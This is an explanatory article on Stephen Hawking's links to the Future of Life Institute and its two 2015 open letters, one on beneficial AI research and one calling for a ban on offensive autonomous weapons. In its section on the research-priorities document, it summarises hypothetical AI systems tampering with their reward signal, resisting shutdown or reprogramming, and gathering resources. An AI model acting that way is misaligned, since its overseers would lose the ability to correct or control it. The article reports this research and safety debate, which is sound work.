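# Stephen Hawking and the Future of Life Institute's 2015 Open Letters on AI

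## Hawking's role at the Future of Life Institute

In 2015 the English physicist Stephen Hawking signed two open letters on artificial intelligence (AI) hosted by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The January letter, which FLI made public on 11 January, called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The July letter, which AI researchers presented in Buenos Aires on 28 July, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Thousands of other people signed the same letters, and the evidence suggests that Hawking did not write them, though much of the press reported them as his warnings. He advised FLI and had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI in 2014.

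Hawking (1942–2018) worked on gravity and cosmology, and his best-known discovery was that black holes slowly evaporate. According to the Future of Life Institute's short biography, *Stephen Hawking*, he was Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge from 1979 to 2009 and was still a director of research there when he died. He was not an AI researcher. He had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a motor neurone disease, and spoke through a computer.

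Five people founded FLI: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who became its president; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher at Boston University. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* dates it to May 2014, the month of a launch event at MIT. By either date, FLI was less than a year old when it released the January letter. Tegmark wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) that almost everyone on the team was a volunteer.

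Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People who worry that superintelligence poses an existential risk usually argue that a machine able to design better machines might improve itself repeatedly until nobody could control it. The subject was fairly new to newspaper readers in 2014. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched British newspapers for articles that mention both AI and existential risk and found about 200, the earliest from 2007. Nerlich credits the founding of a Cambridge research centre in 2012 with putting existential risk "on the media map".

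### What Hawking said about AI in 2014

Hawking and three co-authors wrote in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". The British newspaper The Independent ran the article on 1 May 2014, while the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. The co-authors were Tegmark; Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate and fellow MIT physicist; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

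The four authors wrote that, in the near term, armed forces were considering weapons that choose and eliminate their own targets, and that the UN and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty against them. In the medium term, AI might bring both great wealth and great economic dislocation. In the longer term, they saw no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level, because no physical law prevents particles from performing more advanced computations than those in a human brain do. They also repeated the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 point that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design. They concluded that the impact of AI depends in the short run on who controls it, and in the long run on whether it can be controlled at all.

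The argument from physics shows that such machines are possible, not that they are likely or near, and the article said only that an explosive transition was "possible". It argued that if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, people would not simply leave the lights on and wait, yet this was more or less how the world was treating AI. It described little serious research on the problem outside four nonprofit institutes, one of which was FLI. The author notes under the article did not mention that Tegmark had co-founded FLI, or that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all advised another of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

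The Independent named only Hawking in its headline. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, a notice about the same piece under another title, lists Tegmark first and Hawking third. So it is hard to tell how much Hawking wrote even of this article, which he certainly co-signed.

Seven months later, in an interview that the BBC aired on 2 December 2014, Hawking made the remark that people now most associate with him. He had been asked about his speech equipment, and the conversation turned to AI because the equipment used a basic form of it. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* explains that Intel had built him a new communication system, and that the British company SwiftKey had helped with software that learned from his writing and suggested the next word.

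Space Daily's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), a report from the news agency AFP, quotes Hawking more fully than the BBC did. He first said that the primitive forms of AI that already existed "have proved very useful", then that he thought the development of full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC paraphrased the praise lower down its page and cut the words "But I think" from the start of the famous warning, which made it sound a little more certain than it was. By full AI, Hawking meant something that could match or surpass humans. He said it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, and that humans could not compete because their biological evolution is slow.

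In December, Hawking repeated the May article's argument about self-improving AI with less caution. The article had described runaway self-improvement as a possibility, whereas he now said that it "would" happen once people had built the AI. The remarks that the BBC and AFP printed also left out the article's closing appeal to work out how to get the benefits of AI and avoid the risks. The BBC included a dissenting view from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time" and thought AI would be a force for good. The rest of the interview covered terrorism on the internet and why Hawking wanted to keep his robotic voice. The line about the end of the human race does not appear in either of the letters he signed the following year.

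### The advisory boards

Hawking was advising on existential risk before FLI existed. In January 2013, Vice reported that he had joined the board of the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, which later became CSER. Tallinn had founded it a few months earlier with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. By May 2014, Tegmark and Russell were also on CSER's advisory board, according to a notice on the Cambridge philosophy faculty's website (Moss, 2014). Tallinn also co-founded FLI, so FLI drew on a circle that Hawking already belonged to.

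Hawking sat on FLI's Scientific Advisory Board. In *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*, FLI's 2018 tribute, Tegmark called him a "founding member" of the board, though he was not one of FLI's five founders. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, from January 2015, lists him on the board with the entrepreneur Elon Musk, Rees, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) also lists the actor Morgan Freeman, who had appeared in *Transcendence*. By 2022, according to Wikipedia, the board had 14 members, including Russell, Wilczek, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi and the actor Alan Alda.

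The members of this board did not run FLI. FLI's annual report credits the institute's leadership and administration mainly to an unpaid board of directors and to volunteers. The report calls Hawking an "advisor" and does not include him among the core team and volunteers it thanks by name.

### What Hawking did for FLI

Hawking's documented work for the Future of Life Institute is mostly public speaking and endorsement. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking AI speech*, announced on 13 May 2015 that Hawking had just given a talk on the opportunities and challenges of future AI at a Google conference outside London. Tegmark thought of the talk as "A Brief History of Intelligence", after Hawking's bestseller *A Brief History of Time*. In its annual report, the institute describes the same talk as an explanation of the goals of the "beneficial AI movement", its name for the effort it had helped start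 that January. The report's other entry for Hawking is a question-and-answer session on Reddit.

In 2017 Hawking endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines for AI research and policy that came out of an FLI conference in California that January. He was one of more than 5,000 signatories. Some of his advocacy had no direct connection with FLI. In October 2016 he spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre in Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* took its title from a phrase that had already appeared in the Independent article. In the speech, Hawking described both the benefits of AI and dangers such as autonomous weapons and "new ways for the few to oppress the many".

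Tegmark's tribute is the warmest account of the relationship. He wrote that Hawking "tirelessly helped us highlight the importance of long-term thinking" and was unafraid of "sounding the alarm" about powerful technology, from nuclear weapons to AI. As a friend's obituary, the tribute is bound to be generous, and it gives few details. Tegmark did recall that Hawking sometimes answered emails faster than Tegmark's graduate students did. If Hawking commented on a draft of either letter, he most likely did so by email, but Tegmark did not say what the emails were about.

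### Whether Hawking helped to write the letters

Hawking advised the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2015 open letters on AI, but nobody on record credits him with helping to draft them. Neither role implies that he did, since advisers do not necessarily write what an organisation publishes and a letter may already be finished when people are asked to sign it.

The best evidence on Hawking's role in the January letter is the priorities document that accompanied it, which lists the research questions the signatories supported. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote the published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and describe it as the basis for the letter. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the acknowledgements they credit Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, both of FLI, with "major input" on the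 first version, and thank 18 more people by name for feedback. Hawking is not one of the 20. They also thank "many others", so he may have made a passing comment, but it would be odd to leave out a larger contribution from the most famous scientist in the group.

Russell and colleagues also drew on the people who attended FLI's conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Hawking was almost certainly not among them, although no source says so outright. He is not in the list of participants in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), but that list is incomplete. It also leaves out the writer Sam Harris, who appears in the group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Hawking is not in the photograph, or among the organisers, speakers and panellists whom FLI names on the same page. The caption identifies 79 people, and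 FLI's annual report also gives 79 participants, which suggests that the photograph shows everyone who attended, though FLI may have got its figure by counting the people in the picture.

One piece of evidence does connect Hawking with the letter's wording. In their 2014 Independent article, he and his co-authors wrote that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence", that nobody could predict what people might achieve once AI magnified it, and that the eradication of "war, disease, and poverty" would be high on anyone's list. The priorities document has nearly the same sentence, but it leaves out war and calls the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". The January letter also has that last phrase, as quoted in an NPR report from the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2015). A thought published under Hawking's name therefore reached the letter.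 However, Russell and Tegmark had put their names to both the article and the priorities document, and the simplest explanation is that one of them reused the passage.

Accounts of the July letter differ on whom to credit, but none credits Hawking. According to the NPR report on GBH, the letter was Russell's idea. Vice's *Australia's Leading AI Expert Is Worried the Army Is Creating a Terminator* calls Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, its author. Both can be true, since Russell may have proposed the letter and Walsh written it, and they announced it together in Buenos Aires. FLI claimed a supporting role. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had "helped organize" the letter. On the letter's own page, the Future of Life Institute (2015) describes its role as hosting the letter, checking signatures and managing the list, and it refers journalists who want the press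 release to Walsh.

Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, lists Hawking among the notable signatories in its copy of the letter. His entry gives his Cambridge post and a physics prize but does not mention FLI, while the entries for Tegmark and Tallinn identify them as FLI co-founders.

FLI did give credit when one of its advisers led the work on a letter. A third open letter of 2015, on the digital economy, came from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and a team of economists and business leaders. In its annual report, FLI lists Brynjolfsson as a member of its Scientific Advisory Board and writes that he "spearheaded" the effort. For the July letter, FLI names Russell, Walsh "and others" in the same report. Hawking's entry covers the Google talk and the Reddit session.

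## What the January letter asked for

The January letter's only request was for research. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop or slow the building of AI, and they did not ask for a law. The letter has four paragraphs and about 450 words. It mentions possible harm only in passing, and the details are in the priorities document.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The letter came out of the Future of Life Institute's first conference, held in Puerto Rico. The institute kept journalists out and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission, so that people could talk candidly. It did not make the conference public until afterward, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

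The programme had sessions on economics, on law and ethics, and on how and when people might build human-level AI. Another session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about the runaway self-improvement that Hawking had described to the BBC. Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in that session. After lunch on the Saturday and Sunday, the organisers left two hours for "free play" and small-group discussions on the beach.

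The priorities document covers much the same topics as the programme. Both include the joke that if self-driving cars halved deaths on American roads, carmakers would get thousands of lawsuits instead of thousands of thank-you notes.

The letter circulated at the conference, according to a participant's note on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015). Many of the first signatories probably read it there. Hawking almost certainly did not attend, so he must have received it some other way.

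Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to explain the letter's timing. He was the executive director of CSER, which had helped organise the conference. He wrote that new methods such as deep learning had brought fast progress on problems where there had been little for years, including image and speech recognition, and that effects on society that had seemed far off "now suddenly seem pressing". He was thinking mostly of jobs, legal liability and weapons. According to most experts, he wrote, human-level AI was at least decades away, and possibly centuries.

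*AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on FLI's website on 11 January, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reprinted the text the same day. FLI's page for the letter now gives the publication date as 28 October 2015, which cannot be the original date. The same October date appears above FLI's press release on research grants, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), although the text of the release begins with the date 1 July. FLI most likely moved its older pages to a new website that autumn.

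### The text of the letter

The January letter opens with a short history of the field. For about 20 years, AI researchers had concentrated on building "intelligent agents", systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them. By intelligence they meant, roughly, the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. Shared mathematical methods, more data and faster computers had produced "remarkable successes" in tasks such as speech recognition, machine translation and driving.

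In the second paragraph, the signatories argue that once a system is commercially useful, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, so companies invest more in research and get further improvements. They describe "a broad consensus" that AI research is progressing steadily and that its impact on society will probably grow. They call the potential benefits "huge" in the sentence about disease and poverty that resembles Hawking's 2014 article. The paragraph ends with the letter's only reference to harm, a call for research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", but the signatories give no example of a pitfall.

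In the third paragraph, the signatories "recommend expanded research" aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial, and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They present this as a continuation of earlier work, especially a panel on the long-term future of AI that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened in 2008–09. They expect the research to involve economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science. In the fourth paragraph, they say that such research is important and timely and that people can start on it today.

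The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "threat", "extinction", "superintelligence", "safety" or "weapon". "Law" appears once, in the list of academic subjects. The signatories do not address any government or company.

Readers can still find a warning in the text. Saying that machines must do what people want implies that they might not, and the word "pitfalls" implies some danger. But this warning is far milder than one about the end of the human race, and about as strong as what a chemist would imply by calling for research on safer solvents.

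### The priorities document

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* describes the attached document as 12 pages long. The differences between its versions matter for establishing what people endorsed in January. Russell and colleagues last updated one version on 23 January 2015, 12 days after the letter, so the earliest signatories may have read something slightly different. The later published version has several additions, including a question about whether oppressors or terrorists would favour autonomous weapons. In another addition, in the conclusion, Russell and colleagues write that some people have called their agenda "anti-AI" and that they "vigorously contest this characterization". This rebuttal looks like a response to how people received the letter during 2015. Everything described below was already in the 23 January version.

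Russell and colleagues divide their questions into short-term and long-term ones. In the short-term part, they first ask when and in what order machines will take over different kinds of work, how that will affect wages, and which policies would help, such as retraining or a basic income. They point out that some groups have not needed to work, such as the aristocrats of antiquity and many citizens of present-day Qatar, and ask what determines whether such people flourish. The legal and ethical questions concern privacy, autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. One question is how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near-certainty of expensive damage.

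The technical questions come under four headings.

- **Verification** means proving that a system has the formal properties its designers wanted ("Did I build the system right?").
- **Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not behave badly anyway ("Did I build the right system?").
- **Security** means preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- **Control** means keeping people able to correct a system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?").

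Engineers can already verify some ordinary software. The document's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. AI is harder to verify because a robot has to work in places that its designers only partly know. A proof about such a system therefore shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

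Such a proof can be correct and still fail to protect anyone, because the assumptions φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirement. To illustrate the second failure, Russell and colleagues borrow a robot vacuum cleaner from the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. Its designers tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own dust container. The best way to follow the instruction is to dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up and dump it again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. No proof would have caught the mistake, because the robot does exactly what its specification requires, and nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the specification against.

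The long-term part concerns systems that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues write that researchers' estimates of the probability of building such systems vary widely, but that few would confidently call it negligible, given how badly experts have done with such predictions. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and Britain's Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Russell and colleagues do not predict that anyone will build these systems. They argue that a modest investment in AI research makes sense even if the probability is merely "non-negligible", just as it makes sense for a family to insure its house without thinking it will probably burn down.

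This is a good argument for spending a little money, and it is not used to justify anything more drastic. The comparison with insurance makes the research look somewhat better than it should, because an insurer knows roughly how often houses burn down and has promised to pay if one does. In 2015 nobody had figures like that for AI or could promise that the research would help.

Several of the long-term questions are the vacuum cleaner's problem on a larger scale. It would be very hard to write down everything people want from a powerful system that acts in many areas of life. Russell and colleagues give the example of turning a whole body of law into a mathematical goal. Even a literal translation is far beyond anyone's ability, and it would work badly because legislators expect people to interpret laws flexibly. Another approach is to train a system with rewards, but a sufficiently capable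 system might learn to tamper with the reward signal instead of doing the task. Russell and colleagues therefore suggest research on systems that work out people's preferences for themselves. One candidate is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers another actor's goals. Russell had helped develop it around 2000.

A capable system might also resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct or ill will. Staying on helps a system achieve nearly any goal, so one that chooses whichever actions best complete its task may avoid shutdown. For the same reason, it may resist reprogramming and try to acquire resources such as information. Russell and colleagues call systems without these tendencies "corrigible" and consider research on them "tractable and useful". Systems that rewrite themselves are also harder to verify. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently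 powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine that relies on proofs cannot straightforwardly prove that an equally powerful successor is trustworthy.

The intelligence explosion comes last. Russell and colleagues mostly quote other people on it, and the quoted views differ. The AAAI panel had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but thought more research would be valuable. Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of AI, a long-running project that began in 2014, had raised the concern that people might lose control of superintelligences and that these "would threaten humanity". This passage, on the eighth page of the attachment, is the closest either document comes to Hawking's remark to the BBC. The next question in the Stanford text is whether such outcomes are possible at all.

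### Who signed it, and when

AI researchers head the list of signatories. Russell is first and Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, is second. The three founders of the London AI company DeepMind follow soon after, as do Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, leading figures in deep learning. Hawking is 46th. AI Magazine, the AAAI's quarterly, reprinted the letter in its Winter 2015 issue with the names in the same order.

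Hawking's place in the list probably reflects his profession rather than when he signed, although an editor's note in the magazine could mean that the names are in order of signing. The first 35 people all work in AI or computing. The next five are entrepreneurs and investors, including Musk in 37th place, and the six after them are academics mostly from other fields, ending with Hawking. He did sign early, since CSER named him as a signatory on 11 January.

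The number of signatures depends heavily on the date, and accounts of the letter often give one figure without the other.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2015 | over 70 | CSER |
| 12 January 2015 | more than 150 | The Register |
| 18 January 2015 | more than 4,000 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| Winter 2015 | nearly 7,000 | AI Magazine |
| 2016 | over 8,000 | Russell and colleagues |
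| 2026 | 11,251 | FLI's page for the letter |

The text of FLI's page still has the phrase "over 8,000", although the counter above it shows 11,251. The wording of the letter on the page has not changed since CSER printed it on the first day.

The letter committed its signatories to little, which helps explain why the list was so broad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had argued for years that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. LeCun thought such fears far-fetched. Both could sign a call for research on making AI do what people want, though neither would have signed the other's account of the danger. A signature is therefore poor evidence of how worried the signatory was. Hawking was very worried, but people know that from his interviews.

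### Musk's $10 million

Four days after the letter came out, Musk gave FLI $10 million for the kind of research the letter recommended. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. Kumar quotes Musk's explanation for the gift: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk said he agreed with the researchers who had signed the letter.

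*January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) reports that applications opened on 22 January. FLI received nearly 300 and on 1 July announced 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million. Musk provided $6 million of this. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, added $1,186,000 after reviewing the proposals and concluding that there were more good ones than Musk's money could fund. The extra money also helped to fund projects lasting only one or two years, for which there was little room in Musk's gift because it had to be paid out in equal parts over three years.

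Many of the projects took up questions from the priorities document. Three teams, at Berkeley and Oxford among other places, would study how machines could learn people's preferences by watching what they do. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon would work on AI systems that explain their decisions, and Benja Fallenstein at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values. Dietterich's project was about systems that detect situations they cannot handle. A study of how to keep AI weapons under human control received $136,000, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, and $1.5 million went to a joint research centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives the centre's funding as £1 million, for the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, which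 Hawking advised.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choices but had doubts. The main risk, it wrote, was that the research might "simply turn out not to contribute usefully" to AI safety. It also thought deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, perhaps because some strong applicants had withdrawn between rounds. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance, and leading laboratories may not have thought a grant that small was worth the work of applying. In hindsight this was a real gap, since nearly all of today's powerful AI systems use deep learning.

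FLI did use Hawking's name when it announced the grants. In the press release, Kumar lists him with Musk and Bill Gates among the "high-profile figures" who had voiced concern about unintended or even disastrous consequences of powerful AI. The release then discusses the letter, and the only signatories it names are research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. FLI thus presented Hawking's concerns separately from the researchers' request, at least on this occasion.

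### What FLI asked for later

In 2015 nobody at FLI was publicly asking for AI research to slow down. In the July press release, Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is to accelerate as much as possible and the next is to steer. Open Philanthropy listed "counterproductive regulation" as a possible harm of drawing attention to the field, though on balance it expected its grant to make such regulation less likely.

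Unlike the January letter, FLI's later open letters called for a halt to some AI development. In March 2023, FLI called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. In 2025, it called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably. FLI's website shows 134,015 signatures for the 2025 statement, about 12 times as many as for the January letter. Hawking died in March 2018, before either of these later letters was published.

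## What the July letter on autonomous weapons asked for

In the July letter, AI researchers asked for a ban on a kind of autonomous weapon. Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented the letter on 28 July 2015 in Buenos Aires, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. The letter is about as short as the January one. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* counted 437 words and called it "more Facebook post than rallying cry".

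Diplomats had by then been discussing such weapons for more than a year. Human Rights Watch (2015), which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, says the campaign began in April 2013. That November, the 120 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They met in May 2014 and again in April 2015, when more than 90 countries sent diplomats and military experts. At the second meeting, no country said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons, and only the United States and Israel said explicitly that they were keeping the option open.

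Russell told delegates at the April meeting that AI researchers were beginning to see autonomous weapons as damaging to their field's reputation, and that several professional associations were moving towards a vote on the question. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), the CCW's members were due to decide on 13 November whether to continue the talks, so the letter came out about halfway between the two meetings. More than 270 engineers, roboticists and computing experts had already called for a ban in October 2013, in a statement that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control organised.

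### The definition and the argument

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is an armed quadcopter that can search for people who meet certain criteria and kill them. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones if people make all the targeting decisions. It also excludes cruise missiles, which may steer themselves for hundreds of kilometres but fly to a target that a person has chosen.

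The signatories begin by saying that the deployment of autonomous weapons is "practically if not legally" feasible within "years, not decades". They then give one sentence to the usual debate, in which supporters argue that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties and opponents argue that it makes going to battle easier. They do not try to settle this debate, and say the key question is whether a global AI arms race starts.

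The signatories fear an arms race because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need expensive or hard-to-obtain materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories think it would then be only a matter of time before terrorists, dictators and warlords got them on the black market. They consider the weapons ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group.

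The signatories also write that an arms race is "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead, but they do not explain why. According to Human Rights Watch, once one country has the weapons, others may feel they must follow to defend themselves. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes an arms race as states pursuing short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. This is plausible, but it also shows why a ban would be hard to get, since the countries that expect to gain most from being first would have to agree to it.

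The signatories also argue that few AI researchers want to build AI weapons, and that most worry that anyone who did would "tarnish their field" and turn the public against AI. Chemists and biologists supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and physicists supported those against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. The laser ban is the closest precedent. CCW members agreed to it in 1995, before armies had used the weapons widely. Human Rights Watch recalls that the United States and others opposed the ban at first. They dropped their opposition because they saw that their own forces would be better off if nobody had such lasers than if everybody did.

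The harms described in the letter all come from people who use the weapons. The letter does not mention superintelligence, human extinction or machines that turn on their makers. Walsh wrote in The Conversation that the call for a ban did not depend on robots becoming sentient. This helps explain why Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio signed, although both had earlier told a Popular Science writer that apocalyptic fears about AI were largely irrelevant and bad for the field.

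At least one signatory, the journalist George Dvorsky, read the letter as an attempt to prevent a scenario it does not mention. In Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, he defended the letter by describing a future in which rival AI systems, more intelligent than people, fight each other too fast for anyone to follow. He wrote that the signatories, himself included, were trying to avoid this "end-game scenario".

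### The request

In the letter's last sentence, the signatories call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They do not define "offensive" or "meaningful human control", and the scope of the ban depends on both.

Another writer in The Conversation, who opposed the letter's approach, pointed out that the word "offensive" apparently makes defensive autonomous weapons acceptable. The campaign wanted to ban all fully autonomous weapons, and The Cipher Brief also describes the letter as more flexible than the campaign. The Phalanx gun on warships can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, and few people would call that an attack. It is harder to classify a drone that circles an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Popular Science imagines a swarm of drones built only to destroy other drones, which finds its targets in a crowd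 and blows itself up before anyone can intervene. Its makers could call the swarm defensive even though it would kill civilians.

The meaning of the other phrase, "meaningful human control," was just as unsettled. A British nonprofit had coined it in 2013, and it soon spread through papers and presentations. Heather Roff, a political scientist at the University of Denver who signed the letter, told Popular Science that everyone liked the way it sounded, "but what does it mean?" Roff had just won one of FLI's research grants to study that question, worth $104,000 for a year according to Popular Science. FLI was therefore funding research into what the phrase meant when it helped publish a letter whose only demand depends on it.

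The letter also does not specify who should impose the ban, whether it should cover development as well as use, or how anyone would check countries' compliance. It does not mention the UN or the CCW, and it includes no request for AI researchers to refuse military work.

In the January priorities document, Russell and his co-authors asked whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law. They also asked whether, if such weapons ought to be illegal, anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban and enforce it in practice. By July, Russell and Tegmark supported a ban, but the letter does not answer the questions about definition and enforcement. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because people can want a treaty before they know how to word it. The UN meeting in April may have changed Russell's mind, or he may already have supported a ban and kept that view out of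 a document meant for broad agreement.

### Who signed it

The letter's full title calls it an open letter "from AI and Robotics Researchers", and its text is written on behalf of that profession. FLI lists the researchers separately from "other endorsers", and Hawking, as a physicist, is presumably one of the endorsers. The researchers included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff, as well as at least 14 current or past presidents of AI and robotics organisations. Other well-known signatories included Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

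As with the January letter, the number of signatures depends on when someone counted.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2015 | more than 1,000 | Human Rights Watch |
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others | Tegmark |
| later in summer 2015 | more than 2,700 researchers | The Conversation |
| undated, probably late 2015 | 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others | Stop Killer Robots |
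| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others | Stop Killer Robots |
| 2024 or later | 34,378 in all | Future of Life Institute |

The first figure probably counts people who had signed before the release. By the time the total passed 20,000, only about one in seven signatories was an AI or robotics researcher. FLI's page now shows 9 February 2016 as the publication date, but the text below it gives the July date.

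### The case against a ban

Within days, Evan Ackerman argued against the ban in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering society's magazine. Gizmodo and Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* both quote the article at length. Ackerman thought a ban could not work because companies want most of the same things from drones as armies do. A delivery firm, for example, also needs a quadcopter with more autonomy, longer endurance and a bigger payload. Small commercial models were possibly already as advanced as military ones, and cheaper.

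Ackerman also argued that autonomous weapons might save lives. Soldiers follow rules of engagement, and sensors can answer many of the questions in those rules, such as whether the target has a weapon, whether it is pointing at you and whether it has been fired. A self-driving car that is 5 percent safer than a human driver is worth having even though it sometimes crashes, and Ackerman asked whether people are likewise obliged to develop armed robots if they could reduce casualties. He conceded that such robots might make it easier to decide to use force, but wrote that this had been true of every weapon since the first thrown rock. Ron Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, took a milder view. In Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015), he is "not averse to a ban" but wants research to continue for now because these weapons might harm fewer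 civilians than human soldiers do.

The signatories were mainly worried about who would own the weapons, which the argument about saving lives does not address. A machine that identifies people accurately would be more useful to a warlord bent on ethnic cleansing than one that makes mistakes. Ackerman thought the signatories were assuming that armed robots are more likely than soldiers to kill by mistake, but they do not say so. Vice's writer was glad that Ackerman had made his case, but acknowledged that careful targeting helps only if programmers and commanders care about sparing civilians, which is "hardly a given". Human Rights Watch doubted that robots could obey the laws of war. Those laws forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians outweighs the military gain, and Ackerman's questions about who is holding a gun do not help with that judgement.

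His argument about enforcement is much better, and the letter supports it. If the weapons need no rare materials, inspectors have little to look for, and a legal drone may differ from an illegal one only in its software. Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology who sympathised with the ban, told Gizmodo that any AI research could end up being used for war. The Cipher Brief adds that a ban might restrict law-abiding countries but not terrorists.

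Human Rights Watch answered that a treaty stigmatises a weapon, and that the stigma restrains even countries that have not joined. A treaty would not stop a terrorist from arming a shop-bought drone, but it might stop arms manufacturers from mass-producing autonomous weapons, which is what the signatories feared most. A ban could therefore be worth having even if some people evaded it, provided the main military powers accepted it or felt some pressure to act as if they had.

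### The treaty talks since 2015

Countries have still not agreed on a treaty. The CCW now has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. That September, Tegmark's institute co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin at the CCW's review conference in November.

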